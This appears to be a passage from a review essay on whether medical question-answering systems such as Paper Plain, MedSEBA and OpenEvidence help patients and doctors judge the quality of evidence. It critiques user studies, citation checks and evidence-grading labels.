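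### Are newer papers a safer bet?

Vladika and Matthes also tested whether their system did better with newer or more frequently cited papers. They used 327 everyday health questions with a definite yes or no answer and scored the system with F1, calculated separately for the two answers and then averaged. The system scored 50.0 when it could use any paper published since 1980 and 58.7 when it could use only papers from 2020 onwards. Requiring at least 100 citations raised the score from 53.1 to 59.1.

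They conclude that favouring recent and highly cited papers improves the answers. But a strict filter also leaves fewer papers in the vote, and using fewer papers raised the score even with no filter for date or citations, from 44.6 with 100 papers to 62.9 with only the best match. The higher score beats all the filtered scores, so some or all of the apparent benefit of newer papers may have come from using fewer of them. The practitioners had also written their answers recently, with the latest research available, which would favour newer papers.

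The publication date of a single paper is a weak clue for a reader. Abstracts that led the model to the correct verdict dated from 2012.6 on average, and those that led it to the wrong one from 2009.3, with a typical spread of eight to ten years in each group. If the dates roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen abstract from the correct group would be newer than one from the wrong group only about 60% of the time. Citation counts were an even weaker clue, with a median of 30 in the correct group and 26 in the wrong group.

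### Making a medical paper easier to read

A medical paper contains some of the information readers need to judge the study, but they have to find and understand it. *Paper Plain* (August, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a reading tool for patients who turn to medical research. The tool lists eight questions beside the paper, such as "What did the paper find?" and "What are the limitations of the findings?", and automatically finds the words that answer each one. When the user clicks on a question, the tool jumps to the paragraph containing those words and shows a plain-language summary by GPT-3 next to it. It also summarizes whole sections and defines medical terms.

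The researchers recruited 24 college graduates with no professional medical experience through a freelancing website. Each person imagined being a patient and read two papers, one on lupus and one on a herniated disc, for ten minutes each. Each person used two of the four versions of the display, so 12 people used each version. The table compares the full tool with an ordinary PDF.

| | Paper Plain | Ordinary PDF |
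|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (median, out of 5) | 2 | 4 |
| Own understanding (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 2 |
| Confidence in having found everything relevant (median, out of 5) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly (mean, out of 7) | 3.67 | 3.50 |

People found the paper much easier to read and felt they understood it better, but their comprehension scores were almost the same. Both scores were above the 1.75 expected from guessing, so people learned something with either display.

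The comparison gave Paper Plain little chance to show a benefit, because August and colleagues chose comprehension questions that people couldn't answer from the summaries or the highlighted paragraphs. They wanted to make sure that the summaries did no harm. The higher confidence is still a concern, and the researchers warn that non-experts can be too sure of their understanding of science.

One participant read only the summaries of the answers for one paper, rated the reading very easy and their understanding 5 out of 5, but got only two of the seven questions right. Most participants also used the original text, at least when a summary seemed vague. Another participant checked every summary against the paper because a machine had written them. They found no false statements but noticed that one summary had left out the share of patients who recovered after surgery.

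The study provides little evidence about what people do when a summary is wrong. GPT-3 sometimes made things up, and in one case it called peptides, which are small protein-like molecules, a surgery. When this happened, the researchers generated the summary again, up to five times, and picked the best version by hand, whereas a patient using an automatic system would see the first version.

The paper's illustration contains a misleading summary. The original paragraph is about peptide drugs for lupus, none of which had been approved. One was still in late-stage trials despite "controversial results", and another had failed to meet its main goal in an earlier trial. According to the summary, a drug is being tested and "seems to help" people with lupus. The summary alone would leave readers more hopeful than the evidence justified, but they could correct the mistake by reading the original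 paragraph beside it.

Paper Plain may still help people reach the information they need to judge a study. Everyone who used it got to the end of the paper, but several people with the ordinary PDF got stuck in the technical background. Authors often discuss a study's weaknesses near the end, and one of the tool's questions leads straight to that discussion. In the magnesium paper, a paragraph on weaknesses might have mentioned that there was no comparison group. The Paper Plain researchers didn't test whether people who read about a study's limitations trusted its findings less.

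### Journal evidence beside a web page

*Explainable online health information truthfulness in Consumer Health Search* (Upadhyay, Knoth and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine that ranks health pages partly by how closely they resemble medical journal articles on the same question. When a user opens a page, the display highlights the sentences most relevant to the question and shows matching sentences from journals.

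The engine's truthfulness score for a page *d* is a weighted average of its similarity to the journal articles *j* found for the question:

truthfulness = w₁ · cos(d, j₁) + w₂ · cos(d, j₂) + … + wₙ · cos(d, jₙ)

Here cos is a standard measure of how similar two texts are. The weights add up to 1, and articles that match the question better get at least as much weight as the others.

This score measures similarity, but similar texts can disagree. "Vitamin D cures COVID-19" and "vitamin D does not cure COVID-19" share a subject and nearly all their words. In one example from the paper, a web page mentioned "rumours" that vitamin D helped to cure the disease. The journal sentences matched to it described vitamin D as a "potential strategy" and explained why it "might be expected" to reduce infections. A reader would think the rumour had scientific backing, although the journal sentences contain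 speculation and no trial results. The same web page stated elsewhere that vitamin D was not a cure.

The researchers also tested whether they could identify credible web pages by measuring how similar the pages' sentences were to journal sentences. In the best version, a randomly chosen credible page would score higher than a randomly chosen non-credible one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

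Eighteen master's and doctoral students experienced in language technology and search then tried the display and answered a questionnaire. Most thought the journal evidence gave them enough information, at least partly, to assess whether a page was truthful. Only a minority thought one highlighted sentence was enough, and some weren't sure whether the journal articles were trustworthy. Given the students' experience, patients might be even less sure. The researchers recorded only the students' opinions. Testing whether the students rejected the false pages would have been more informative.

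### Twenty studies at once

A display could also show many studies instead of one. *MedSEBA* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) describes a system that finds 50 papers in PubMed for each question and keeps the 20 most relevant. GPT-4o then writes an answer with citations and classifies each paper as supporting a "yes", refuting it or doing neither. The user sees each paper's year, journal, number of citations, abstract and most relevant sentence. Charts show how many papers are on each side and how the balance has changed over the years.

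This solves much of the problem with the 1998 ginkgo passage. A patient would see that it comes from one paper among many and could notice if later findings tended to contradict it.

Counting papers gives every study the same weight. The 2018 ginkgo paper, which drew on four randomised trials, would count the same as the one from 1998. Twelve small studies without comparison groups would outnumber eight large trials. Another chart plots each paper's citations, but citations measure attention more than quality. The screen doesn't list the type of study or the number of patients separately, so the user has to find them in the abstracts.

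The count also depends on the model classifying each paper correctly. When Vladika and Matthes asked in their 2024 study whether stress can promote dementia, their earlier model counted one abstract as a no, although the abstract reported that stress in midlife had been shown to cause cognitive problems and that only the mechanism was unknown. The newer system uses a stronger model, which probably makes fewer such mistakes, but anyone who saw only the chart couldn't notice them.

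Ten of the researchers' colleagues, two with medical training and eight computer science graduate students, tested the system. Each tried at least three questions of their own. They gave the system a usability score of 81.7 out of 100, above the usual benchmark of 68. Nine of the ten found the retrieved studies relevant, eight found the supporting and refuting labels sensible, and seven found the highlighted sentences related to the question.

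These are good ratings for a prototype, though colleagues may give higher ratings than strangers would. They don't show that the charts improved anyone's judgment, because the test didn't compare people's answers with correct ones. A chart with a clear majority could help people see that a claim is doubtful, or it could make them certain of a claim that many weak studies support.

### What systems for doctors leave out

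In their 2024 review of 79 studies, Kell and colleagues found that even systems for doctors rarely considered the quality of evidence. Only two studies ranked papers by the strength of their evidence, based on features such as study design and journal. The others gave a letter to the editor the same weight as a major guideline. Both studies found that the ranking made the search more accurate. The covidAsk team's attempt to favour recent papers and high-impact journals did not improve accuracy, possibly because study design is a better guide than a journal's reputation.

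One of the seven studies with user evaluations tested a system that grouped answers by treatment and tagged them with the patients and outcomes studied. Tags like these could help a doctor notice that a study's patients were unlike her own, but the benefit participants reported was that the grouping helped them find answers.

Kell and colleagues also report that no system communicated a level of confidence in its answers or sources, which seems slightly too strong. In their own scoring, they credit one system with communicating uncertainty, and the 2012 *Usability survey of biomedical question answering systems* describes another, EAGLi, as listing its answers with levels of confidence.

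EAGLi's confidence levels don't seem to have removed the need to check its answers. The survey compared three systems without recruiting users, and the researchers often still had to read the abstracts to validate EAGLi's answers. They also thought its many ratings and views could be confusing. Neither a high confidence level in EAGLi nor dark orange shading in the Basque system means that the evidence is strong.

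### When doctors open the sources

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers clinical questions from medical literature and lists its references. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *Your doctor is most likely consulting this free AI chatbot, report says*. Most doctors NBC asked said they clicked on the sources only when they got an unexpected result.

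Checking only surprising answers is a sensible way for doctors to save time, because answers that conflict with what a doctor already knows are more likely than most to be wrong. But it misses wrong answers that sound right, and it works poorly in fields the doctor doesn't know well. As a hypothetical example, suppose wrong answers surprise a doctor 60% of the time in her own specialty and 20% of the time elsewhere. Even if every check revealed the error, she would miss 40% of wrong answers in her specialty and 80% in other fields.

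Doctors often ask AI tools about fields other than their own. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA* of more than 270 million questions that US clinicians put to OpenEvidence. Just over half were about a decision for a specific patient, and 70% of surgeons' questions were about nonsurgical topics. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the same study, reports that 35% to 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty. The study did not assess whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

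Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, and most were recent and from prominent sources, but they didn't assess whether the papers supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 evaluations, found that the tool sometimes misinterpreted evidence that it had cited accurately. A doctor can find that kind of error only by reading the source.

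The answers in the test by Lotan and colleagues averaged about 33 citations each. Doctors usually spend three minutes or less on a question, so they could open only one or two of the cited papers and would have to guess which ones mattered.

Doctors who can open a cited paper may still not find it easy to check. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a small test in which five physicians used a system that shows its sources. All five found the publications, but one couldn't find the relevant passage, and they rated the system lower for ease of verification than for ease of use.

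Many people seem to prefer sources in which an expert has already weighed the evidence. *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches* reports that people who received literature searches from librarians opened about 10% of the links to research papers and 38% of the links to UpToDate, a service in which experts summarise current research for health professionals. There were only 88 UpToDate links, and people may have opened them because the summaries were quicker to read. But someone who reads a good expert summary doesn't have to judge each study from a passage.

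*Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* (2026), a piece of professional guidance, advises doctors to choose tools that cite sources and then to evaluate those sources themselves. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) questions whether they can, citing a growing number of studies in which physicians failed to recognise errors in medical information from AI. If doctors struggle with this, it is unrealistic to expect patients to do it.

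### Would a label help?

A system could help readers judge the evidence by displaying a rating of its quality beside the answer. OpenEvidence introduced such a feature, EvidenceGrade, in July 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that the feature uses GRADE, a framework that medical researchers developed for rating how well evidence supports a conclusion. Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, which falls if, for example, the trials were badly run, had too few patients or had conflicting results. OpenEvidence's ratings run from A (strong evidence) to D (minimal evidence).

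A label like this could help the woman with kidney disease judge the magnesium advice. She couldn't tell from the paragraph that the study had no comparison group, but she could see a D on the label. A plain sentence might work even better, such as "All 11 patients took magnesium, so the study can't show whether it helped".

Separate details would be less reliable. The date helps with ginkgo but is a weak clue in general. The number of patients would show readers that a study had only 11 people, but a study of 4,000 can still be badly designed. Readers may also be too impressed by a big number, as some participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were by statistics.

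Showing a conflicting study seems the most promising approach, judging by the second passage in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. But that passage settled a general-knowledge question, and medical questions often remain open after a second study. Readers might side with the better-argued paper, as people did with Si and colleagues' opposing explanations. A display that put the two ginkgo papers side by side would probably need to explain why the later one deserves more weight.

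Warnings can also make people doubt good information. Kell and colleagues mention an experiment outside medicine in which a reminder that "correlation is not causation" made people more cautious about reasonable claims too. A low grade could likewise make people doubt sound advice that rests on limited research, which may be the best evidence available for rare diseases.

To find out whether labels help, researchers would need to measure both acceptance rates described earlier, with and without labels. The answers would need to be fully supported by their passages but rest on evidence of differing quality. The tests of Paper Plain, the Milan display and MedSEBA didn't make this comparison for study type, date, sample size or conflicting findings. I know of no such test of EvidenceGrade, though one may exist.

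The test should also include strong studies of people who differ from the reader in medically important ways. A large, well-run trial of magnesium in healthy adults might be graded A, which could falsely reassure the woman with kidney disease.
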